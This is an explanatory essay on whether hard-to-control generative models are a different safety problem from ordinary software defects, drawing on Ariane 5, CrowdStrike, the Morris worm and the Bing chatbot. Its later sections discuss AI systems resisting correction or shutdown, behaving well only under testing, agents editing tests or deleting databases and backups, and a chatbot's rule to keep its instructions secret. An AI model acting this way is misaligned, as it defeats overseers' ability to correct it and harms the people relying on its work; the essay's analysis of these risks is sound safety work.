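# Why generative models that are hard to control are treated as a different safety problem from ordinary software defects

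## What a software defect is, and what it means for a generative model to be hard to control

A software defect, or bug, is a flaw in a program's code or design that makes the program depart from its specification, an advance statement of what the program must and must not do. A generative model is a system that produces text, images, code or actions, and its behaviour comes from numbers set by training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. When an ordinary program misbehaves, engineers look for the place where the code departs from the specification. With a generative model there may be no such place, because the computer can do every multiplication correctly and the output can still be something that the operator did not ask for or had expressly ruled out. This is a steering failure, where steering means any way of directing a model's output, whether by written instructions, further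 training, or changes to the model's internal activity.

Researchers disagree about whether steering failures are a new kind of safety problem. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by a defect, and engineers have a fairly exact vocabulary for defects.

### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the vocabulary in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), after work that began with a joint committee in 1980. A system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and the specification describes that function. A failure is the event in which the system's service stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

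Suppose a programmer at a bank writes "less than" where the rule calls for "less than or equal to". That is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. When a customer makes a payment that exactly matches her balance, the comparison gives the wrong answer, which is an error, and the bank refuses the payment, which is a failure. The input that activates the fault, in this case a payment equal to the balance, is called its activation pattern. Not every error causes a failure, since the program may overwrite the bad value before anything uses it.

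Some failures of ordinary software are less clear-cut than this example, because they are open to dispute or hard to reproduce. Avižienis and colleagues define failure against the system's function, not its specification, so a system can comply with every line of its specification and still fail its users. In that case the fault lies in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was one. Avižienis and colleagues also call a fault solid if engineers can activate it reliably and elusive if they cannot. They hold that most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

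Engineers follow a routine to repair a defect. They first find an input that reproduces the failure, then trace the failure to the fault (diagnosis) and change the code (correction). If a full correction will take time, they may first isolate the fault with a patch or a workaround. They then check that the change has broken nothing else, which Avižienis and colleagues call nonregression verification and most programmers call regression testing. In everyday practice, the input that exposed the bug becomes a permanent test that every later version of the program has to pass.

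Testing for defects requires a way to tell a right output from a wrong one. Testers call this the oracle problem, and for faults made during development they usually compare the output with the specification. Without a specification, a tester can still dislike an output but has nothing to check it against.

### Ariane 5, flight 501

The European launcher Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, it swerved off its path, broke up and exploded. The inquiry board, chaired by Lions, traced the loss to a single arithmetic operation (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996).

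The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure its attitude and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one stood by in case the other failed. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The routine still ran for about 40 seconds of flight because Ariane 4 had required it. It calculated BH (horizontal bias), a quantity that depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number into a 16-bit signed integer.

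A signed 16-bit integer can hold values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, BH always stayed within this range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so BH exceeded the range and the processor raised an exception, the signal that it cannot complete an operation. The specification required the system to report the exception, store the details in memory, and shut down the processor. The standby unit did this first. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later, for the same reason, and sent out a diagnostic pattern that the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles sharply to correct a deviation that had never occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

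In the taxonomy's terms, the unprotected conversion was a fault that lay dormant through years of Ariane 4 flights, and the new trajectory was its activation pattern. The failure of the reference units then acted as an external fault on the main computer, which is how a failure in one component spreads through a system.

The board could also explain how the fault arose. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow in this way, but protected only four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that the three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. That reasoning was wrong for BH. Lions found no evidence that anybody had checked it against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

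Investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch site, read out their memories and examined the code. They also ran the software in a ground simulation of the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events. Lions considered the technical causes established "beyond reasonable doubt". The board recommended switching the alignment routine off after lift-off, which is a patch. It also recommended two measures that do the job of a regression test: writing trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and running complete simulations, with as much real equipment as possible, before any mission.

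The Ariane accident is the textbook software bug, although the specification was also at fault. The supplier had followed the specification when it made the unit shut down, and the Lions inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors" together. The accident is still an ordinary defect because the board could write down exactly what was missing from the code and the specification, and anyone could then check whether the next version had it.

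### How a generative model is made

Nobody writes the corresponding lines of a generative model. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) defines as a model trained on large amounts of text to predict words in sequences. Engineers choose its structure, in effect a very long chain of multiplications and additions containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. A training program feeds in a passage of text, takes the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

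The training program is ordinary software, with a specification, and can have ordinary bugs. The training objective, to make the text in the collection as probable as possible, is also exact. But it only specifies prediction, and doesn't determine which answer a user should get to a question or which requests the model should refuse.

Developers try to supply that in a further round of training. People write examples of good answers, or compare two answers and mark the better one, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The people who do the marking usually get a written guideline, which is closer to a specification, but it affects the model only through the examples. The weights are fitted to those examples and don't contain the guideline's clauses, so how the model handles a request unlike any of the examples depends on whatever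 pattern happened to fit them.

The model produces its answer by sampling one token at a time. It assigns a score to every possible next token, and a standard formula makes each token's probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is its score and T is a setting called temperature. If there are three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and under 2% at a temperature of 0.5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

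A generative model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so testers have to estimate how often an unwanted answer appears. If one kind of unwanted answer appears once in 10,000 conversations, a tester who tries 1,000 has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, while a service with a million conversations will produce it about 100 times. Chance is only part of the difficulty. An operator can make the answers repeatable by lowering the temperature until the model practically always picks the highest-scoring token, but there is still no document that specifies which answer is correct.

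Operators also steer models with written instructions. Microsoft calls its chatbot's instructions the metaprompt, and gives "communicate in the user's language of choice" as an example line. The system passes the metaprompt to the model along with the user's message, the recent conversation and the top search results, and the model computes its next token from all of these inputs, so it is a little misleading that Microsoft's list of key terms describes the metaprompt as a program. Willison (2023) reproduced a set of such rules attributed to the Bing chatbot. One was not to disclose its internal name, Sydney. Another was to decline any request to reveal the rules, which were "confidential and permanent". The rules were public by 9 February 2023. Such instructions make some outputs more probable and others less so. They read like a specification, but no part of the system executes them the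 way a processor executes code.

The last step is to connect the model to tools. An ordinary program checks the model's output for requests in an agreed format (run this search, edit this file, send this message), carries them out and feeds the results back as new text. A model that repeats this loop many times with little supervision is an agent. The tools have specifications, often very precise ones, but what the agent should do with the tools depends on a task description in everyday language and on its scope, the set of actions somebody has authorised it to take. People seldom write the scope out in full. For example, a person who asks an assistant to tidy a folder does not add that it should leave the payroll files alone.

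Controllability, as formally defined in control theory, is the extent to which an operator can steer a model from any starting point to the outputs they want, using the means available. A model that is hard to control scores badly on this measure but can still be harmless, so "hard to control" is a weaker description than the "loss of control" that official bodies define and worry about.

### The Bing chatbot of February 2023

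Microsoft gave the public a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Microsoft had taken part in adversarial testing of the model since late summer 2022, and its staff had tested the chatbot itself in numerous further rounds.

Within days, users were publishing strange conversations. According to Fortune (2023), when a reporter from *The Washington Post* identified themselves as a journalist after a series of questions, the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such episodes, includes a conversation in which the chatbot generated declarations of love and comments about the marriage of a reporter from *The New York Times*. In another, with a reporter from The Verge, it generated a claim that it had operated the webcams of Microsoft's own developers.

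*The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's post about the chatbot's first week, describes both ordinary software defects and behaviour that was hard to control. Users had reported bugs such as slow loading, broken links and incorrect formatting, many of which Microsoft had already fixed in its daily releases. Microsoft had also found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or give replies that didn't fit its "designed tone". It offered two explanations: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model tended to reflect the tone in which people addressed it. No daily release had fixed this problem, and the company thought it might need to add a tool for starting afresh.

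In its next notice, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (a turn is one question and one reply) and each user to 50 turns a day. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. A few days later, Microsoft added that internal testing would not typically have found such long and complex sessions.

Lions's board could point to a conversion instruction and recommend a change, whereas Microsoft shortened conversations by limiting the number of turns. Microsoft never put it this way, but that is the remedy one would expect when there is no faulty line to correct. The company could not remove the behaviour from the model directly, so it kept users away from the conditions that triggered it. A workaround alone is weak evidence of this, since conventional engineers also ship workarounds while they look for the real fault. But two months later, in April, Microsoft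 still described the turn limit as its remedy for what it now called conversational drift, and it was still evaluating other approaches. It had described the conditions under which the problem arose without identifying a fault in the taxonomy's sense.

The problem also became less acute, so a failure can evidently become manageable even when there is no line of code to correct. By September 2023, whatever else had changed by then, Microsoft allowed much longer conversations with the chatbot, with a limit of 30 turns. OnMSFT quoted Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin as saying that almost nobody reached the limit and that it served mainly to slow down automated traffic.

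### Four things that people run together

Complaints about generative models often lump together situations with little in common.

Sometimes a model fails at a task because it lacks the capability. Capability is what a model can do, as distinct from whether it does what is wanted. A language model with no access to fresh information cannot report the score of a match in progress, no matter how users word the request. Microsoft admitted in its first-week post that it had trouble with live sports scores. For factual questions, such as those about figures from financial reports, it planned to send the model four times as much source material.

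Sometimes the model can do the task but does it unreliably. In an April document, Microsoft warned that the chatbot's summaries may contain statements that appear in none of the sources, and said early evaluations suggested this was more common with calculations, financial figures and exact dates. The same model would get many such questions right.

In other cases the model competently does something its developers did not intend. It replied fluently to the *New York Times* reporter, kept track of what he had written, and mentioned his Valentine's Day dinner. The replies worked as romantic dialogue, but Microsoft had not built a search assistant to produce romantic dialogue. A model's consistent tendency to pursue something other than what its developers intended is usually called misalignment, though one conversation is weak evidence of such a tendency.

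Sometimes the model does exactly what a malicious user asks. Microsoft responded to misuse with measures including mandatory accounts, a code of conduct and classifiers, which are separate models that flag harmful text.

These categories overlap, and how one classifies a case largely determines what kind of problem one thinks it is. The claim about the webcams could be an unreliable answer, since the model presumably made it up in the same way as a wrong date, or it could be competent fiction that nobody had asked for. Microsoft said that users had "prompted/provoked" some of the replies, which puts part of the blame on them, although a reporter who asks a chatbot about its inner desires is hardly attacking it.

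There are three positions in the argument, which is mainly about models that perform unreliably and models that competently do the wrong thing. Hardly anyone disputes that a model may lack an ability or that people misuse tools. Some researchers hold that these unreliable or competently wrong models differ in kind from software defects and are more serious, because there is no specification for the model to violate, there is no line of code for an engineer to correct, and the skill that makes a model useful also makes it effective at doing the wrong thing. Others hold that a product that does what its maker ruled out is a broken product, and that the maker has the same duties to the public to test and repair it, and the same liability, as for any other product. Safety engineers take a view between these. They hold that a system can cause harm even when every component works as designed, and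 that their profession has dealt with such hazards since long before generative models existed.

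## The case for a difference in kind

Researchers who regard steering failures as a new kind of danger tend to make their case in pieces, often in essays about something else. Put together, it consists of five premises and a conclusion:

1. Training produces a model's behaviour and nobody writes it, so when the model misbehaves there is no line of code to blame.
2. Tests only sample a model's behaviour, so they cannot show that a fault has gone.
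3. A defective program usually stops or gets worse at its job, whereas a model that has gone off course carries on competently in the wrong direction.
4. A capable enough model may respond to attempts to correct it.
5. One model runs as many copies, and all the copies share its failures.

Therefore the harm has no limit of the kind that a product failure has.

One way to test the argument is to look for ordinary programs that satisfy its premises. If some satisfy a premise, that premise can't by itself make generative models a different kind of problem, although models may satisfy it to a greater degree.

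### Behaviour that nobody wrote

The worry that people may not control what a machine learns is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Anyone who believes this will probably also believe that people can always step in and change what the machine does. As a counterexample, Wiener pointed to programs that had recently learned to play checkers.

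A simple checkers program scores each possible move. It measures a few features of the resulting position, such as the pieces gained and how freely the pieces can move, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. In the crudest programs the weights never change. A learning program goes through the record of earlier games from time to time and works out which weights would have corresponded best to winning.

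Suppose a programmer sets a game-playing program's weights at 1 for a piece and 0.1 for each available move. A capture that gains one piece but loses five available moves then scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the program makes it. If learning raises the weight on available moves to 0.3, the same capture scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the program does not make a capture that its programmer would have made. According to Wiener, 10 to 20 hours of playing and learning could make such a program markedly better than its programmer. He concluded that these machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

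Wiener's programmers chose the features, but in a language model training determines those as well. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts such models with everyday software. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of them as "grown more than they are built". A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that option. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produces one word and not another, or why it is usually accurate but occasionally wrong.

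Bowman (2023) wrote in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that, in practice, developers had no reliable way to steer their models. Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, was reporting what he took to be a fairly common view among the people who built them. Prompts and further training produced useful systems, he wrote, but could not guarantee suitable behaviour in every plausible situation, or even ensure that a model would behave as suitably as its abilities allowed.

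Developers did not plan some of the models' most useful abilities either. OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and its developers apparently discovered this only after training it. Several months after the model went into wide use, researchers found that it also did better on hard problems when they asked it to write out its reasoning.

When a model misbehaves, there is no faulty code to find, and the cause can be hard to find in the training data too. FineWeb, a public collection of training text, contains about 11 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 85,000 years to read. Even reading all of it might not reveal the cause, because unwanted behaviour can come from the combined effect of a large part of the data rather than from a single bad passage. Developers therefore tend to train a misbehaving model further on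 new examples and hope that the change carries over to situations they haven't tried.

Some people who see a difference in kind say that AI is not software at all. Critics correctly reply that it is, because a program multiplies the weights and most software consists of instructions together with data. But calling AI software does little to explain its behavior, just as calling the human body chemistry does little to explain why somebody changed jobs. It is more useful to ask whether engineers can find something to change and predict what the change will do.

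Faults are much harder to diagnose in models than in programs, but this is a difference of degree, and it may shrink. Amodei reports that Anthropic had identified over 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would put the identified share at around 3%. He would still bet strongly that researchers will be able to diagnose problems reliably from a model's internals within five to ten years. If he is right, engineers will be able to say what has gone wrong inside a model even though nobody wrote it. Wiener made a similar concession in 1960, allowing that people could perhaps, in principle, eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but he objected that this understanding might come too late.

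### Tests, copies and the CrowdStrike update

Testing can show that a system's failure rate is probably low, but no number of tests can justify confidence that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

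Programmers have long said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and this is true of every kind of software. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish. Testers try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and sometimes miss one that triggers a bug.

The security company CrowdStrike missed a defect in its Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Falcon checks activity on a computer against detection rules, which the company updates frequently. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the program's failure to a new type of rule introduced in February 2024. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months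 this had no effect, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in its 21st field, which accepts any value, so the program did not need to look up the missing one.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a rule that specified an actual value for the 21st field. The program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. More than 8 million Windows systems got caught in reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

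In the vocabulary of faults and failures, the mismatch was a dormant fault and the new rule was its activation pattern. Several layers of testing missed it. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test also passed. A separate program that checked new rules before release was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be there. CrowdStrike blames a "confluence" of issues rather than one bad line, and it classes the file that set off the crash as configuration data, not code. The company's report is evidence against the claim that ordinary software always fails because of a line that somebody can point to.

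Ordinary software and generative models differ in how they can be repaired. CrowdStrike added a bounds check, an instruction that compares the requested position with the length of the list before reading anything. The check works for every rule the company will ever write, tested or not, and a programmer can see why by reading the code. The company also changed its build tools to count the fields automatically, and in doing so confirmed that no other type of rule had the same mismatch on any platform. It could then write that the scenario "is now incapable of recurring".

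No developer can give that guarantee about a model after another round of training. But such guarantees are narrow even in conventional engineering. A bounds check guarantees that a program will not read past the end of a list, but nobody has a corresponding check for "never mistakes a harmless file for an attack". Developers can also give narrow guarantees about a model by wrapping it in ordinary code. If the surrounding program holds no payment credentials and has no way to get them, the model can't make a payment through it, whatever text it produces. So the premise about testing applies to all complex software, and more so to models, because most of their behaviour can be checked only by testing.

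The CrowdStrike update is an even clearer precedent for the premise about copies. Millions of machines ran the same program, received the same file and failed in the same way. The two inertial reference units on Ariane 5 also ran the same software and failed in the same way.

Copies of one program are a problem because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers examine every insurance claim and each misses one fraudulent claim in ten. If they err independently, only one fraudulent claim in 1,000 gets past all three. If they are copies of one program, they all miss the same claims, and one in ten gets through. Copies of a generative model fall somewhere between. They draw their answers at random and may answer the same question differently, which makes them slightly less uniform than copies of a conventional program.

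A model can have a wider range of uses than ordinary software. The same one may be drafting contracts in one office and running a database in another, so a shared weakness can turn up in places that have nothing else in common. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that artificial systems are far easier to duplicate than brains. Copying also makes repair easier, because one corrected version can replace all the faulty ones. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% as many of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online as before it. The company now releases new rules in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger ones, pausing at each stage to check for problems. A model's developer can do the same, but this is a good defence only against failures that show up early.

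### Programs that keep going

A crash at least stops the software and makes the failure obvious. Eight million computers restarting over and over can do enormous harm to the people who depend on them, but everyone can tell that something is wrong, and the computers do nothing else in the meantime.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, observe that software usually fails by freezing, crashing or getting stuck, whereas agents increasingly fail by continuing to act in ways their users don't want. In their invented examples, an agent told to reduce a company's costs cancels an essential emergency service, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests edits the tests, and an agent told to clear a backlog of insurance claims denies them all. Each agent does what its instruction literally required, so without close inspection the result looks like a success.

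The comparison with genies, who grant wishes exactly as worded, goes back at least to Wiener, who used the sorcerer's apprentice and the "Monkey's Paw" to make the same point. He advised people who start a machine they cannot interrupt to make quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want. However, one of his examples involves no learning and could happen with any simple control program. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

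Real programs can also keep operating competently after a fault. On Ariane 5, the main computer went on steering with meaningless data after the reference units had shut down. The premise therefore depends heavily on the word "usually", and the Morris worm of 1988 is the hardest case for it.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another across a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released one from MIT on 2 November 1988. According to Radware's *Morris Worm*, he said its purpose was to gauge the size of the network. It got into Unix machines through flaws in their mail and other network programs and by guessing weak passwords. Before installing itself on a new machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. If so, it usually left the machine alone, but one time in seven it installed another copy anyway. By the usual account, Morris added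 this rule because administrators could otherwise have protected their machines by running a harmless program that imitated the worm.

The rule overwhelmed the network because it let the worm keep multiplying after every vulnerable machine had a copy. At that point, each copy that visits r machines an hour still adds about r/7 new copies an hour, so the total grows exponentially and doubles roughly every 4.9/r hours. For illustration, at ten visits an hour the total would double about every half hour, until the machines became too slow to run anything.

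Administrators who came in the next morning found dozens or hundreds of unexplained processes on their machines. New ones appeared faster than anyone could kill the old ones, and restarted machines were overloaded again within minutes. Radware estimates that the worm affected around 10% of the 60,000 machines then connected, and eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) gives the same share. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, more cautiously reports thousands of affected machines and many days of disruption.

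Morris's program was fairly small and had no trained weights, yet it worked well, spread beyond his control, and did something he apparently had not intended. He did mean it to enter other people's machines without permission, so the case isn't a pure one, but it still shows that hand-written code can keep working competently while doing the wrong thing.

The worm could use only the methods of entry that Morris had given it and could not find new ones. Teams at Berkeley and MIT captured copies, translated the machine code into a readable form, and could then see every method it would ever use. Once administrators had closed those routes, the worm had no other way in.

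Small obstacles are less likely to stop an agent than a conventional program, because an agent may come up with a method that nobody gave it. Defective programs constantly run into missing files, refused permissions and unexpected replies, and most of them stop there. These obstacles act as safety measures, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Suppose that five of them stand between a mistaken course of action and serious harm, and that a conventional program has a 50% chance of getting past each. It gets past all five about 3% of the time. An agent with a 90% chance of getting past each gets past all five about 59% of the time. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is real. In one of the 2026 cases that Schneier and Raghavan cite, an agent ran into a problem during a routine task, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting a company's database and its backups.

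The ability to find ways around obstacles is also why people buy agents. Developers can remove a defect from a conventional program without making it worse at its job, but an agent that gave up whenever it was refused permission would be safer and much less useful. Wiener compared this to slaveholders wanting slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible.

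Ordinary software has no good precedent for this version of the premise, in which failures get round obstacles. But Schneier and Raghavan present part of the problem as old, since people have never been able to state their intentions completely and have relied on other people's judgement to fill the gaps. In their view, the main change is that a machine now carries out an instruction faster, and fewer people have to agree first. They have proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure the gap between instruction and intention, so they assume that the gap comes in degrees.

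### Failures that work against their own repair

Carlsmith is concerned with failures in which the system that has gone wrong acts against the people trying to fix it, and begins by contrasting them with failures of other dangerous technologies. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown may be terrible, but it is passive. Contamination, for example, is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't "trying" to spread or to avoid being cleaned up.

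Carlsmith limits this claim to AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power, including the effects of being switched off by people. In 2021, Carlsmith judged that the AI systems of the time lacked some combination of the last two properties.

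A system of this kind selects plans that lead to outcomes its objective ranks highly. If its objective differs from what its developers intended, they will want to retrain it or shut it down when they find out. Plans that lead to retraining or shutdown will generally do worse by the system's objective than plans that don't, so the system will tend to select plans that prevent or avoid correction, whatever its objective is. This argument assumes only that the system plans and has a mistaken objective, so it doesn't depend on malice or a survival instinct. It also explains why Carlsmith singles out the pursuit of power, since money, computing capacity and freedom from interference are useful for nearly any goal.

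If the reasoning is sound, testing has a worse problem than small samples. The estimate of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, based on 3,000 clean tests, assumed that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A system that can tell when it is being tested, and whose plans go better if it passes, may pass all 3,000 tests and then behave quite differently after release. Amodei compares the problem to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them, where the answer may be worth something but nobody would rely on it.

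Bowman describes a milder version that involves no plan. He writes that more capable models are better at recognising the particular circumstances of their training, so they are more likely to learn to behave as expected in exactly those circumstances and to behave competently but unexpectedly elsewhere.

Carlsmith gives an example from a much simpler system, taken from an account by Luke Muehlhauser. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was running a simulation of evolution and wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms could replicate. He had the system pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms soon evolved that recognised the test environment and stopped replicating while in it, so they survived and replicated quickly outside it. Ofria then randomised the inputs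 to the test environment to make it harder to recognise. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, and enough of them avoided deletion to keep replicating quickly.

Nobody would credit these simulated organisms with intentions. Ofria's test removed the ones that replicated quickly while he was measuring them, so those that replicated quickly only at other times took over. Any procedure that penalises only visible misbehaviour risks favouring hidden misbehaviour. Training a neural network differs from simulated evolution, so the example can't show that language models do this. But it does show that a system can defeat a correction without anything like a human-level plan, which makes a weak form of the premise easier to believe.

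Ordinary software offers a partial precedent here too. Carlsmith concedes that computer viruses are a closer analogy than reactors, and the worm's one-in-seven rule was a countermeasure against people who wanted to stop it. But Morris had planned that countermeasure in advance, and the worm did not change when the teams at Berkeley and MIT worked out a defence he hadn't anticipated. The closest existing parallel to Carlsmith's case is the contest between computer security staff and human intruders, who do change their methods, but there the intelligence comes from the intruders rather than the software.

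Carlsmith himself gives some reasons to doubt that the premise will ever matter much. Many tasks don't seem to call for planning or strategic awareness, so companies may do most of their business with systems that have neither. Products that don't behave as intended also sell badly. If house-cleaning robots tended to kill people's cats, he expects that manufacturers would struggle to make a profitable robot, and that not many cats would be killed. And although capable systems may get better at avoiding detection, people may get better at detecting them. Carlsmith replies that the dangerous systems will be those that behave well enough, for long enough, to be attractive, and that a company with a competitor close behind may release one despite its doubts.

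Carlsmith also estimated the probability of his full argument, which has six steps. The first is that such systems become feasible, the fifth is that they permanently disempower humanity, and the last is that this disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so six steps at 60% each would come to just under 5%. Carlsmith's own estimate for a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 was about 5% in April 2021, and he raised it to over 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith, who has worked out this argument most fully, therefore thought it considerably more likely than not that at least one step would fail, though he calls his estimate subjective and highly unstable.

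Evidence of deception and power-seeking was thin for years. Amodei, who takes the danger seriously, wrote in April 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of either in truly real-world settings. Models had deceived people in experiments, but researchers had guided the training in a somewhat artificial way. He could sympathise both with readers who found the theoretical arguments compelling and with those who found them laughable. The three agent incidents from 2026 that Schneier and Raghavan describe mainly illustrate the premise about competence. In each, the agent completed its task in a way that its controllers had not intended, but Schneier and Raghavan do not describe any of the agents as resisting correction.

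Researchers can at least check parts of the premise about correction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims. One is that some systems will recognise themselves as AI and be able to tell whether developers are still training them or have already released them. Evidence that models cannot distinguish a test from real use would count heavily against the premise, because such models would have no way to behave well only in tests. Evidence that they can would not show what they do with that information.

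### How far the conclusion follows

Three of the premises mainly affect how many failures occur and how widely they spread. More failures will reach the public if nobody writes a model's behaviour and tests only sample it, and each failure will turn up in more places if the model runs as many copies. CrowdStrike's software was an ordinary program, and its failure also reached customers in many places, but the harm was limited because the failure was obvious and did nothing to prolong itself.

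The conclusion that the harm has no such limit must come from the other two, about competence and correction, which contribute different things. Suppose the cost-cutting agent cancels the emergency service on a Monday night, and on Tuesday a manager notices, withdraws the agent's access, and restores the service. Someone may have died in the meantime, possibly because the agent was skilled at getting round obstacles, but the failure ends when the manager acts. Carlsmith agrees that systems that don't seek to gain or keep power may cause a great deal of harm, but that the power they already have limits that harm. He finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it became an existential one.

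A system that is competent but doesn't resist correction therefore causes accidents that are worse than most product failures but still come to an end. The exception is an action that is over before anybody can react, which was Wiener's chief concern. He compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he gets no signal of his body's position. The operator has a working off switch but learns too late that he needed to use it. If an agent deletes a database and every backup in a few seconds, withdrawing its access afterwards restores nothing. Even then, the agent can destroy only what it can reach, so the old practice of restricting access still limits the damage. That protection fails if the agent can obtain access that nobody gave it or keep access that somebody has tried to take away.

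## The case that these are broken products

People who regard generative models as broken products point out that somebody decides what an agent can access, how long to test it, whether to monitor it in use and when to switch it off. They can accept that nobody writes a model's behaviour and that its failures may do great harm, but they don't think either fact excuses a company from the ordinary duties of a manufacturer.

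In late September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model over safety concerns, including whether it would stay within its scope. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debated the decision at all. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should release a car knowing its brakes sometimes fail, and he saw no reason to hold an AI agent to a different standard.

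A model can be defective even if no one can find a faulty line of code, just as a car whose brakes fail one time in 500 is unfit for the road even if no mechanic can find the cause. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is meant to do, which would support this view. But while testing one car's brakes shows how that car will stop in heavy traffic, testing each agent alone cannot always predict how several will behave together, according to Baronchelli's research, because the size of the group can change the outcome.

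### Products that do not work

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with his case. It argues that scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether AI systems are fair, explainable or aligned with human values without asking whether the systems work. The paper calls this the functionality assumption. A product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms, and it should not be on the market.

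Raji and colleagues started with a crowdsourced database of over 800 incidents and controversies and selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI, machine learning or data-driven had caused harm by failing. They sorted the failures into four classes.

The first class of broken products is those built for impossible tasks. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on a system that they claimed could infer criminality from a person's face. No engineer can repair such a system, because the only plausible link between faces and crime is bias in whom society labels a criminal. Predicting where crimes will happen is impossible in practice, because it requires accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and nobody has them. Victims report only some crimes, and police find more crime where they patrol more.

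One engineering failure involved English tests for foreign students in Britain. After the BBC uncovered cheating, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for somebody else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the government began cancelling visas. Experts put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. At those rates, the roughly 33,900 invalid results would include about 340 to 10,200 false accusations.

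Raji and colleagues also count missing safety features as engineering failures. Nest sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that its owner could silence by waving, and later found in testing that it could switch off by accident. No sensor can recognise a wave perfectly, but the detector was dangerous because it had no failsafe to keep it running after a mistake. For generative models, this implies that a component nobody can perfect may still be acceptable inside a well-designed product.

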